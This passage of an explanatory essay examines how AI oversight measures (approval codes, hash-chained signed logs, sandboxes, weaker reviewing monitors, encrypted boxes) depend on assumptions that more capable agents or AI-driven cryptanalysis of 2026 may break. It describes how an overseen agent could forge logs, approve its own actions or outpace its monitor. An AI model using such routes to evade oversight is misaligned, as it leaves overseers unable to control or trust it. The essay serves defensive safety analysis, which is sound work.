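# AI oversight that rests on assumptions a more capable system may break

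## What it means for a safeguard to rest on an assumption

An *oversight mechanism* is anything that limits what an AI system can do, records what it does, or checks it for signs of trouble. Examples include a permission setting, a log, a human reviewer, and a second AI model that reads the first one's work. The AI system under watch is the *overseen system*. An oversight mechanism works only while certain conditions hold, much as a door lock works only while no stranger has a copy of the key. Developers keep replacing the overseen system with a more capable one, and some of these conditions held only because the earlier system was not very capable. This is one reason Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), expect current oversight to erode unless developers intervene.

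Suppose a software company lets an AI agent write and test its code. The agent works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A separate program logs each action and attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so that later changes to the entry can be detected. An older and weaker AI model reads the agent's code and log, and alerts an engineer when something looks wrong. This model is a *monitor*, which is any person or program that examines the overseen system's actions, reasoning or internal states for signs of trouble. Nothing reaches customers until an engineer types an approval code, a random number of 40 binary digits that the release server generates anew each time and shows only to the engineer. The server locks after three wrong attempts.

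Under Common Criteria (2017), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the owner of something valuable should be able to show that a countermeasure is sufficient, meaning that it would stop the threat if it worked as described, and correct, meaning that it does work as described. The November 2022 edition states a product's whole security claim in one conditional sentence, and one of the conditions is that the product's surroundings also meet the requirements placed on them.

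The same exercise, applied to the coding agent, gives four conditionals:

| Safeguard | If this holds (A) | then the agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval code | The code is random, the agent has not seen it, and the server locks after three attempts | release code without an engineer, except with a probability of about 1 in 370 billion |
| Signed log | No feasible computation produces a valid signature without the secret key | change a log entry unnoticed |
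| Sandbox | All the hardware, software and settings that enforce the boundary work correctly | affect anything outside the sandbox |
| Reviewing model | The monitor recognises harmful code of the kind that this agent can write | get harmful code through review unnoticed |

The middle column is incomplete. The signed log also needs the key to stay secret and the logging program to see every action, and the review works only if an engineer reads the alerts. Any real arrangement has dozens of such conditions, so picking out A takes judgement. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed at RAND for US Army planners. They count an assumption as important if its negation would force significant changes to the plan, and as vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. Dewar's later book of the same title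 renames the important ones "load-bearing". The assumptions worth writing down are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar also warns that organisations forget the assumptions behind a plan that is going well, because those assumptions become standard procedure and nobody thinks to question them.

### Four grounds for a guarantee

The approval code rests on a theorem that puts no limit on the adversary's ability. Forty binary digits allow 2^40 different codes, about 1.1 trillion. If the server draws one at random and the agent knows nothing about it, three different guesses succeed with probability 3/2^40, and in general *q* different guesses at an *n*-digit code succeed with probability *q*/2^*n*. Computing power does not appear in that formula, so a system that could settle any open question in mathematics would get the same three guesses and the same odds. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization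 of Security*, a survey of machine-checked security proofs, calls this the information-theoretic setting, in which the proof restricts how many queries the adversary can make and bounds the chance of success by an expression in that number. The approval check also has *soundness*, which means that it accepts a false claim (here, that an engineer approved the release) only with small, stated probability. Somebody still has to make sure that the code is drawn at random and that the server enforces the three-guess limit, because the theorem assumes both.

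No theorem of that strength protects the log. An agent with unlimited time could try every possible key until it found the right one, so the guarantee needs a *hardness assumption*, the belief that no feasible computation solves a given mathematical problem. What cryptographers can prove is a link between the scheme and the problem. In Barthe's account, the proof shows how to turn any successful forger into a solver for the hard problem, and in the ideal case

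p(forger) ≤ p(solver) + ε and t(solver) ≤ t(forger) + δ,

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the running time, and ε and δ are very small. Suppose the agent could forge a signature half of the time with a day's computing. Then somebody could build a program that solved the underlying problem almost half of the time in little more than a day. Mathematicians believe that no such program exists, and therefore that no such forger does. The "therefore" is rigorous and the belief is not. Most cryptographic constructions are in this position, according to *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025), because they depend on questions in complexity theory that nobody has settled.

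Cryptographers measure the strength of such a scheme in bits. Its *security level* is the work that the best known attack needs, and *n* bits means about 2^*n* steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. The *security margin* is the distance between what the best known attack can do and what it would need to do to succeed. If nobody can carry out more than 2^80 steps, a signature scheme at 128 bits leaves attackers short by a factor of 2^48. A sound design doesn't help if its parameters are too small. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) recounts how the US government weakened exported cryptography in the 1990s just by mandating short keys. The paper also separates two beliefs that are often held together, one about the hardness of the problem and the other about the adversary's capability. The hardness of the problem is a mathematical question,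 which people can study without knowing what the problem is used for. The adversary's capability depends on the setting, so a company has to make a new argument about it for each setting.

The sandbox depends on its *trusted base*, all the hardware, software and settings that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Relying on this base means assuming that built things work as they should, and people who do so seldom examine all of it. Evaluators working under the Common Criteria standard accept assumptions about a product's surroundings without testing them. One of the standard's examples is that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for an AI coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough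 for a given use. This one relies on several elements without assuring them, including the internet, the company's corporate functions, the decision-maker and the base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied. RobotCorp vouches for how it configured the agent but takes the underlying model on trust. A trusted base can also include physical parts. Judson and Feigenbaum cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An essential element in those crashes was how the control software behaved when sensor readings did not match the actual flight.

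The company relies on the reviewing model because of a measured advantage, without a theorem or specification to support it. Suppose that the company's engineers planted 100 harmful changes in the agent's code and the monitor caught 95. That result applies only to this agent and this monitor on one task. The *capability gap* is how much more able the overseen system is than its monitor at the task that matters. The choice of task is important because spotting a harmful change may be easier than writing one, in which case a model that is weaker overall can still be the better judge of code. But the company knows this only from the test, and the result does not carry over to the agent's successor. Military planners have also relied on such leads. Dewar reports that in 1987 an analysis of proposed doctrine found an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated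 long-range weapons. Once the planners saw it written down, they changed the doctrine to address it openly.

The overseen system's ability affects these safeguards in different ways. It has no effect on the approval code's odds. The reviewing model rests on the assumption that it can recognise what this agent can write, which depends on how the two compare. The signed log and the sandbox are harder to classify. A more able agent makes it more likely that an existing mathematical shortcut or sandbox flaw will be found, though it creates neither. Whether an agent would use such a discovery is a separate question. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) from Google DeepMind sets out how AI control, the research on safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system works against them, conservatively assumes that certain agents are pursuing an adversarial objective.

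### False all along, or true until recently

An assumption behind a safeguard can be false from the start or become false later. An engineer at the company might discover that a setting in the sandbox has left a connection open since the day of installation. The assumption that the sandbox was closed was never true, and for months nobody knew. The second kind of failure occurs if the company replaces its agent with a newer one and the reviewing model, which used to catch nearly everything, begins to miss things. The engineers made no mistake in relying on the reviewing model, because their assumption about it was true when they tested it, but it no longer holds for the new agent.

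Past evidence is more useful for ruling out an undiscovered flaw than for showing that an assumption is still true. Each competent search that finds no flaw gives some reassurance, so a design that many able people have failed to break deserves more trust than a new one. How much more depends on the searchers' ability, and some of that trust is lost when a much more capable searcher appears. A good record offers little protection against an assumption that has stopped being true, because the record comes from overseeing a system that is no longer in use. The repairs also differ. Engineers can close an open connection and keep the sandbox, but they have to replace a monitor that is no longer capable enough for the system it oversees.

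A published safety case from Google DeepMind contains an assumption of each type. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. It reasoned that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a grasp of the model's own circumstances, and tests indicated that the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of six outside reviewers, challenges the reasoning about what harm requires. DeepMind had supported that reasoning with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2012, one erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market within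 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Both were accidents, so they do not show how easily an AI system could do the same on purpose. But a single case is enough to disprove the premise that humans cannot cause such harm, and if the reviewers are right, that premise was already false when DeepMind made it.

The claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities is of the other type. It may have been true of that model, but the reviewers worried that it would not stay true, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to build abilities that undermine the case. The reviewers asked for the case to include a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it if observed. Such behaviour would be an *expiry condition*, meaning an observation,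 fixed in advance, after which people stop relying on a safeguard. Dewar and colleagues used a similar device called a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability.

A hardness assumption can fail because it becomes false or because it was false all along. Faster computers can make a once infeasible calculation feasible, so an assumption that was true becomes false. A *structural attack* uses a newly found property of a problem or design, not just more computing power. Because that property was there from the start, the scheme was just as weak before the discovery, but its users had no way of telling.

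### Gradual and sudden loss

Faster computers reduce a cryptographic scheme's security margin slowly. A thousandfold gain in affordable computing brings an attacker about ten bits closer to breaking the scheme, so people can plot the trend and replace it in time. A monitor can also get worse gradually, catching 95 of 100 planted changes from one agent, 90 from the next and 80 from the one after. The company can see this decline if it repeats the test with every new agent.

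A structural attack comes without warning. Judson and Feigenbaum write that one stroke of inspiration could break a scheme in use, and they regard this as a constant threat to cryptography. Flaws in a trusted base can also come to light suddenly, and a sandbox can go from no known holes to one in an afternoon.

An assumption that starts out true may become false suddenly, just as an undiscovered flaw may suddenly come to light. AI capabilities can emerge with scale, with fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or with scaffolding (the tools and programs around a model) in ways that no requirement specifies, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The company in the example might keep the same underlying model, give the agent better tools, and find that this single update has removed the reviewing model's advantage.

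Some safety arguments depend on capabilities not becoming dangerous between evaluations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* interprets DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as assuming that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models built before the next regular test will stay below the critical level of capability. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It gives an informal theorem that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, based partly on the assumption that before reaching any dangerous level, they will build a system somewhat below it and finish evaluating that system before trying a stronger one. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong and that developers may fail to recognise some dangerous capabilities. An expiry condition has the same weakness,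 because it protects the company only if the warning comes early enough for somebody to act on it.

Sudden failure is worse when it affects several safeguards together. A new agent might be more capable than the reviewing model and also find a flaw in the sandbox that its predecessor would have missed. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. Because this can happen, the company cannot treat its four safeguards as independent chances to stop a problem. The approval code would keep its odds of 1 in 370 billion, provided that the sandbox flaw did not also expose the release server.

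## Safeguards that depend on hard mathematical problems

The signed log in the coding-agent example works only if nobody can feasibly forge a signature, and secure signatures exist only if one-way functions do. A *one-way function* f is easy to compute but hard to undo. Given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible computation finds an input with that output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, but multiplying two large primes is a candidate because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

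Four other uses of cryptography in AI oversight rest on similar assumptions: signed approvals, encrypted model weights, watermarks on output, and running an AI system entirely under encryption. Some need much stronger assumptions than the log does.

### A log that shows tampering

A *hash function* H turns an input of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes. A good hash function is one-way. It also resists collisions, which means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, although countless such pairs exist.

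For each new entry, the logging program computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i),

starting from a fixed value h_0. The latest hash is the head of the chain, and the program signs it. A change to entry 5 changes h_5, which changes h_6, and so on up to the head. To check the log, a reviewer recomputes the chain from the entries and verifies the signature on the head. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agent runs, traces the linking of hashes to work on time-stamping by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites a draft internet standard for agent logs that uses SHA-256 chains with optional elliptic-curve signatures.

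Suppose somebody produces a second log with the same length and head but different entries. We can compare the two logs one step at a time, starting from the end. The final hashes agree, so if the inputs to the last step differ, they form a collision. If those inputs are the same, the previous hashes must agree too, and we can repeat the comparison one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, this search must end in a collision. Anyone who can forge the log in this way can therefore find collisions, with only the extra work of recomputing two chains.

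A *security reduction* is a proof that links a cryptographic scheme to a hard mathematical problem. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that many public-key schemes have such proofs.

The signature on the head needs its own reduction. Leslie Lamport's 1979 design uses only a one-way function, f. The signer picks 512 random secret numbers, two for each bit of a 256-bit head, and publishes f of each. To sign the head, the signer reveals the first number of each pair where the bit is 0 and the second where it is 1. Anyone can apply f to the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published values. To sign a different head, a forger needs at least one number that the signer has kept secret.

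Now suppose that somebody wants to undo f on a given value y and has access to such a forger. They prepare a public key as usual but put y in one of the 512 places, chosen at random. The forger cannot tell which place it is, so a successful forgery has at least a 1 in 512 chance of revealing an input that f maps to y. In symbols,

p(forger) ≤ 512 × p(solver).

Since 512 is 2^9, the proof guarantees about nine bits less security for the signature than for the function. Each Lamport key can safely make only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secret numbers. SLH-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024, avoids this limit by combining a vast number of limited-use keys under a single hash.

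A head can also serve as a *commitment*, a value that fixes some information without revealing it. If the company gives each day's head to an outside auditor, it cannot later swap the entries unnoticed. When the message is short enough to guess, the company hashes it with a long random number r, publishes H(r, message), and later reveals r and the message. It could commit to its list of 100 planted bugs this way before testing the reviewing model, so that nobody could change the list unnoticed after seeing the results.

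If the signature scheme were broken, someone could rewrite the log and sign a new head, but the heads held by the auditor would still expose the change. A failure of collision resistance would be worse in one respect, because a party that chooses an entry's contents could prepare two versions with the same hash, and the auditor's heads would match both. The agent could be such a party, since its own actions supply much of what goes into the entries.

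### What a reduction leaves out

A proof that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a mathematical problem does not cover an attacker who has stolen the key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an AI agent's requests before they take effect. The paper states that the design assumes the keys stay secret and the gateway's host is trustworthy. Someone with enough privileges could rewrite the entire hash-chained log, and the change would be detectable only if an outside party held the chain's latest hash.

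A one-way function can limit the damage from a stolen key. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed logs in which the program replaces its key after each entry with a hash of the old key, then deletes the old one. A thief who takes the current key cannot work out the earlier ones, so the earlier entries stay protected.

Bugs in software can also defeat a safeguard, even if the mathematical problem behind it is hard. Bernstein (2026) asks how many signature keys will be breakable because of bugs in new software for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and defends using an older elliptic-curve scheme alongside the new one. Security proofs can contain errors too. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), AI models found one in the published proof for KINDI, an encryption scheme once submitted to NIST.

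Even a correct proof may cover less than people assume. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates the integrity of a log from its completeness. Hashes and signatures protect the entries the program recorded but cannot reveal an action it never recorded. To find missing actions, Zhao would compare the agent's log with a record the agent does not write, such as the delivery log of a mail server that every outgoing email must pass through.

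### Approvals, weights and watermarks

The engineer in the example types a code to approve a release. If the company wanted approvals for many kinds of action, the engineer could sign each approval instead. The signing program takes a description of the action, a random number used only once, the time and the engineer's secret key. It outputs a signature, which the server checks before acting.

The description has to include the details of the action. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One email matches an approval given four seconds before delivery. For another, the only record is that somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The authorisation server has no approval for that email, so it breaks the policy, whatever the person meant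 by the click.

Kodathala's gateway authenticates users' messages with HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash that both sides compute from a shared secret. By default it rejects any message with a timestamp more than 300 seconds off. It also issues receipts, and it accepted no forged receipt in 25 trials with wrong keys. That result is evidence about the software but almost none about the hardness assumption, since blind guesses at a full-length tag would fail in any number of trials anyone could run. Because the key is shared, the server can compute the same tags as the user, so a tag, unlike a signature, cannot prove to an outsider which of them made it. If the assumption behind either HMAC or signatures failed, the agent could approve its own actions.

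*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the company's oversight, so the company may keep them encrypted with a cipher such as AES. It then has to decide which machines may receive the secret key that decrypts them.

*Hardware attestation* helps with that decision. The manufacturer installs a signing key in the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded, adds a fresh random number from the company's key server, and signs the result. The server checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to approved software, including the logging program and the monitor. It then sends k in a form only this chip can read. It normally does this with *key agreement*, which lets two parties with no shared secret establish one over a line that others can read.

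This arrangement relies on three hardness assumptions. If the cipher were broken, anyone with the encrypted file could read the weights. If the key agreement were broken, an eavesdropper who had recorded the exchange could recover k. If the signature scheme were broken, an unapproved machine could pass as an approved one and receive the key.

The hardware may be a weaker point than any of these. Ordinary computers store identity keys in security chips called TPMs. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), most TPMs older than a couple of years support only two kinds of signing key, RSA-2048 and the elliptic curve P-256. Garrett guesses that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, an attacker does better to attack the chip, but Garrett does not know how much breaking P-256 costs.

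A watermark on text hides a pattern in the choice of words. At each step a language model has several plausible next words. A keyed function F_k takes the last few words and a candidate, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program that picks the words favours high-scoring candidates, and a detector with the key adds up the scores. In 1,200 words of unmarked text the total should be about 600, with a standard deviation of 10, provided phrases do not keep repeating. A total of 650 would occur by chance in about one in 3.5 million such texts.

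The company could use such a mark to recognise its agent's writing where that writing should not appear. The mark depends on the keyed function F_k being *pseudorandom*, meaning that no feasible computation can tell it from a truly random function without the key. If that assumption failed, outsiders could find the pattern, remove it, or add it to text that the agent never wrote. No hardness assumption protects the mark against heavy rewording, which destroys the word choices that carry it.

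### Christiano's encrypted box

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data without decrypting it first. Given the ciphertexts E(a) and E(b), anyone can compute E(a + b) and E(a × b) without the secret key. Addition and multiplication of single bits are enough to carry out any computation of fixed length, so a machine can run a whole program while handling only ciphertext. Craig Gentry published the first scheme of this kind in 2009. Its security rested on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to allow computations of unlimited length also assumes that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under its own public key.

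In a 2010 post called *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano proposed running a dangerous AI system under encryption. The operators encrypt the AI's program and all the data it will need, and keep the secret key somewhere else. The AI's output is also encrypted. After a set time, the operators destroy the AI and test its output, still under encryption. They then decrypt a single bit that shows whether the output passed. In the post, the output is the code of a second AI, and the test checks whether that code is certifiably friendly. If it passes, the operators run the second AI under encryption and decrypt only its final message. Christiano conceded that certifying friendliness is probably extremely difficult. Operators could also use the box for a mathematical question with a single correct answer that a program can check.

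The security argument is again a reduction. Suppose the AI could detectably affect the outside world through the machine's heat or radio emissions. An observer could then tell the AI's encrypted run from an encrypted run of a harmless program of the same size. But if the encryption is secure, nobody can feasibly do that without the key. An ordinary sandbox offers no such guarantee about physical channels, because the machine inside it works on unencrypted data.

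The argument covers only the machine that handles ciphertext. Christiano warned that computations with the secret key might leak it, and suggested that the operators might eventually need a damaged key that could decrypt only an approved output. The mathematics also does not protect people from what they read after decryption, so they have to rely on the test for that. If the lattice assumption failed, the AI might still be unable to escape, but the argument that it could not would no longer hold, and anyone with the ciphertext might be able to read the AI's program.

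The box also hinders other oversight, because a monitor cannot read the reasoning or actions of a system that exists only as ciphertext unless the monitor runs inside the encryption too. Computing on ciphertext also takes far more computing power than computing on plain data. The coding agent could in principle write and test software in such a box, but it could not look anything up on the internet while it worked.

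### How long each safeguard has to hold

A forged approval is useful only while the server would still accept it, so breaking the keyed hash after Kodathala's 300 seconds doesn't make that message usable. Attestation signatures are also short-lived, because a fresh random number ties each one to a single request. The hardness assumption has to hold only until the check takes place, and the company can protect all later checks by changing the scheme before the assumption fails.

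Secrets are different because an attacker can record ciphertext now and wait. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already doing this. If the company encrypts weights in 2026 and needs them to stay secret until 2036, the scheme has to withstand the best attack of 2036. Switching to a better scheme in 2030 would not protect copies already taken. New attacks can also expose old ciphertext, because they exploit weaknesses that were there when the data was encrypted. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that their researchers had found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

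An investigator who opens the log in 2031 needs to know that nobody forged it after the 2026 signature scheme became breakable. The company can keep the log trustworthy for longer by having an independent party sign the old head under a new scheme while the old scheme is still secure. It can't do the same for watermarked text, because it can't re-mark copies it no longer controls. Once outsiders can imitate the watermark, finding it in an undated document is only weak evidence of where the text came from.

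This difference in timing is why Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tells engineers to fix secrecy first. Valsorda adds that authentication, which could once wait, is now urgent too. Replacing a signature scheme is slow because the old one remains a danger until every checker stops accepting it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An attestation chip with a fixed signing algorithm would have that problem, even though each of its signatures matters for only a moment.

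### Which of the five survive in Minicrypt

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, any of which could be ours as far as anyone has proved. One-way functions exist in two of them, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, but only in Cryptomania can two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel. The other three worlds have no one-way functions. One of these, Pessiland, still has plenty of hard problems, but nobody can generate a hard problem together with its solution. Such problems are useless for cryptography, because a legitimate user has to know an answer that an eavesdropper does not. With a one-way function f, the user can get such an answer by choosing x, publishing f(x), and keeping x secret.

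Minicrypt separates the uses that need only one-way functions from those that need more.

| Use | What it relies on now | In Minicrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | A hash function and a signature, often on an elliptic curve | Survives with hash-based signatures |
| Signed approvals | A signature or a keyed hash | Survives with hash-based signatures or shared keys |
| Encrypted weights and attestation | A cipher, a signature and key agreement | The cipher and attestation survive; the decryption key needs another route |
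| Watermark | A keyed pseudorandom function | Survives |
| Encrypted box | Lattice problems | Lost |

"Survives" means that a working replacement exists. A log with an elliptic-curve signature would be forgeable in Minicrypt until somebody replaced the signature scheme. The hash chain relies on collision-resistant hash functions, which may exist in Minicrypt but are not guaranteed to, because nobody knows how to build them from an arbitrary one-way function. But the logging program could pick a hash function at random from a large family after it receives each entry, so that a forger could not prepare two entries with the same hash in advance. Families that are secure when used this way can be built from any one-way function.

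Encrypted weights would require a shared key to be put into the chip beforehand. AI Frontiers compares this to a SIM card, which holds a secret installed by the phone company. Whoever installs or distributes the keys could also read the traffic, so the article suggests splitting that role among, for example, five providers in different countries, at least three of which would have to cooperate to produce a key.

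The encrypted box has no such workaround. Christiano's version uses a public key, but switching to a secret key alone would not help. The key's owner could publish random bits along with their encryptions, and a stranger could combine some of the encrypted bits to send the owner a secret message. That would be public-key encryption, which does not exist in Minicrypt.

In 1995 Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best", since every known scheme was a variant of one of three systems. There are more candidates now, but the main post-quantum schemes for key agreement and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both rest on lattice problems (Menezes, 2026, *A gentle introduction to lattice-based cryptography*). An AI Frontiers article argues that one-way functions are safer because they are so varied that a single trick is unlikely to break them all, while public-key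 schemes need rare, highly structured problems. According to the article, AI also has a real chance of showing that every public-key scheme is breakable. That is speculation, and a much larger claim than breaking any one scheme, and Impagliazzo could not see how anyone would begin to prove it.

The company can use the distinction without determining which world it lives in. If it moves its log to ML-DSA and its key agreement to ML-KEM, one discovery about lattices could break both. Signing the log with SLH-DSA instead would keep it off lattices. SLH-DSA signatures take up at least several kilobytes, compared with about 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, but that adds little data when the log head is signed only once an hour.

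The approval code's odds of 1 in 370 billion involve no hardness assumption, but they hold only if the agent has not seen the code. If the release server sends the code to the engineer's screen over a connection set up by key agreement, the code's secrecy depends on public-key cryptography. In Minicrypt, an agent that could read the traffic might recover the code before the engineer typed it. A key installed by hand on both machines would remove that dependence. A recording of this traffic would not be a lasting risk, since the code is worthless after use. But if the company also sent the agent's weights to a rented data centre over a connection set up by key agreement, a recording of that transfer would remain a risk for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

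## How AI systems weakened hardness assumptions in 2026

A cryptographic scheme can lose security because attackers get more computing power, apply known methods more thoroughly, or find a mathematical property that no earlier attack used. The company with the coding agent can plan for faster computers, but the other two kinds of loss come without warning. AI systems contributed to all three in 2026. Most of their results concern designs that nobody had deployed, deliberately weakened ciphers, or attacks that require too much computation to run. The latest finding concerns cryptography in use today, and its details are secret.

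### More computing power against RSA

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can forge the owner's signatures. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports two new records that month. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

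Neither record needed a new way of factoring. The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps for a number N, leaving out lower-order terms. By this formula the 896-bit number was about 7 times as hard as the 829-bit one. A 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard again, and Weis said that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre graphics processors. A 2048-bit key, the RSA size that Garrett found in older security chips, needs about 2^35 times as much work as the 896-bit number. The September records give no reason to think that factoring is easier than mathematicians believed. They do show that attackers can afford more of it.

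### Known tools against AES and HAWK

AES, the cipher that might protect the company's model weights, scrambles data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. Cryptanalysts test their methods on versions with fewer rounds. Since 2013, the best attack on seven rounds had needed about 2^99 steps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview made this attack 200 to 800 times faster by using a property of the cipher's substitution table that removes the need to guess a value with 256 possibilities.

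The attack now takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), but the attacker must also persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. At 16 bytes each, the messages total about 6 × 10^32 bytes. Because data was and still is the attack's largest requirement, the article's preferred comparison is between versions of the attack that balance data against time. By that measure, the attack's complexity fell from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a gain of less than three bits in 13 years, and the full ten-round cipher is as strong as before.

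At first the model would not search for a weakness, and its early runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times to aim for something new, and the key idea came three days after the last of these messages. An AI system's failure to find a weakness is therefore poor evidence of strength unless someone has recorded how much effort went into the search.

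Anthropic's other July result did far more damage. HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for new signature schemes that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. It assumed that an attacker given two descriptions of the same lattice, or grid of points, would find it hard to compute the rotation that turns one into the other. HAWK's lattices have extra algebraic symmetries, which make the scheme fast. Mythos Preview found that one of these symmetries lets an attacker work with a much smaller lattice. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in lattices.

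The HAWK paper's figures, as *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports them, are these:

| Version of HAWK | What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small challenge version | One call of the main subroutine, simpler cost model | 2^62 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-256 | One call of the main subroutine, counted in logic gates | 2^74 | 2^52 |
| HAWK-512 | Recovering a key, counted in logic gates | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
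| HAWK-1024 | Recovering a key, counted in logic gates | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

Anthropic's summary gives a drop from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, but this pair of numbers is not in the paper's table. Anthropic also writes that the attack halves the key strength. In the gate counts for the larger versions, the number of bits falls by only 28% and 37%, though the new counts are upper limits. Under the less cautious method in HAWK's own specification, the new estimates are near 2^81 and 2^147, about half the original number of bits.

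The attack recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. Nobody can run it against HAWK-512, and the computation it needs still grows exponentially with key size. The general lattice problem also remains unbroken, since the attack fails in other algebraic settings identified in the paper. But restoring HAWK's lost strength would require roughly doubling its key size, and small keys were much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

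This was a structural attack by the definition used so far, because it used a newly found property of the design, but it needed no new mathematics. In 2025 the mathematicians van Gent and Pulles had proved that a suitable symmetry would halve the problem, and had said that nobody knew of one for HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering, found the lack of new mathematics the most worrying part of the result, since the attack only extends well-known, available tools. The symmetry was present throughout the two years of review, and most of what an expert needed to exploit it was already available. The first AI agent to consider the idea also passed it over, judging it infeasible, and a second agent made it work.

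An anonymous preprint from a second group, dated 17 July and later attributed to GPT-5.6 with little human guidance, gives a weaker attack on HAWK that uses a different mechanism. Preventing one company's model from analysing HAWK would not have kept the scheme's weakness hidden for long.

### Failures above the hard problem

Some designs failed completely even though the hard problems they relied on did not. Two Claude models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated-encryption design, with only two queries. The error a model found in KINDI's security proof also led to a working attack. Neither design had become a deployed standard.

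Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose many attacks on published designs and used exact computation to discard those that did not work. Eight designs failed at parameters or claims their designers had stated. One was a lattice-based commitment scheme in which a commitment can be opened to any message. If the company had used it to commit to its list of planted bugs, it could later have produced any list it liked. Another was a signature scheme's hash that gives the same output for two readable messages of equal length, which a tamper-evident log has to rule out. All eight failures were in the designs built on the hardness assumptions, not in the assumptions themselves. The agents found no attack on three further designs, but the work showed that their guarantees were narrower than a reader might have expected.

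A company that adopts a little-known scheme because it is based on a respected mathematical problem has checked only part of what the scheme's security depends on. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* predicts that the most exposed ciphers will be proprietary and lightweight ones that few experts have examined. Obscurity protects these ciphers less now that a publishable attack costs around $100,000 and takes a week.

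### Why symmetric ciphers may be sturdier

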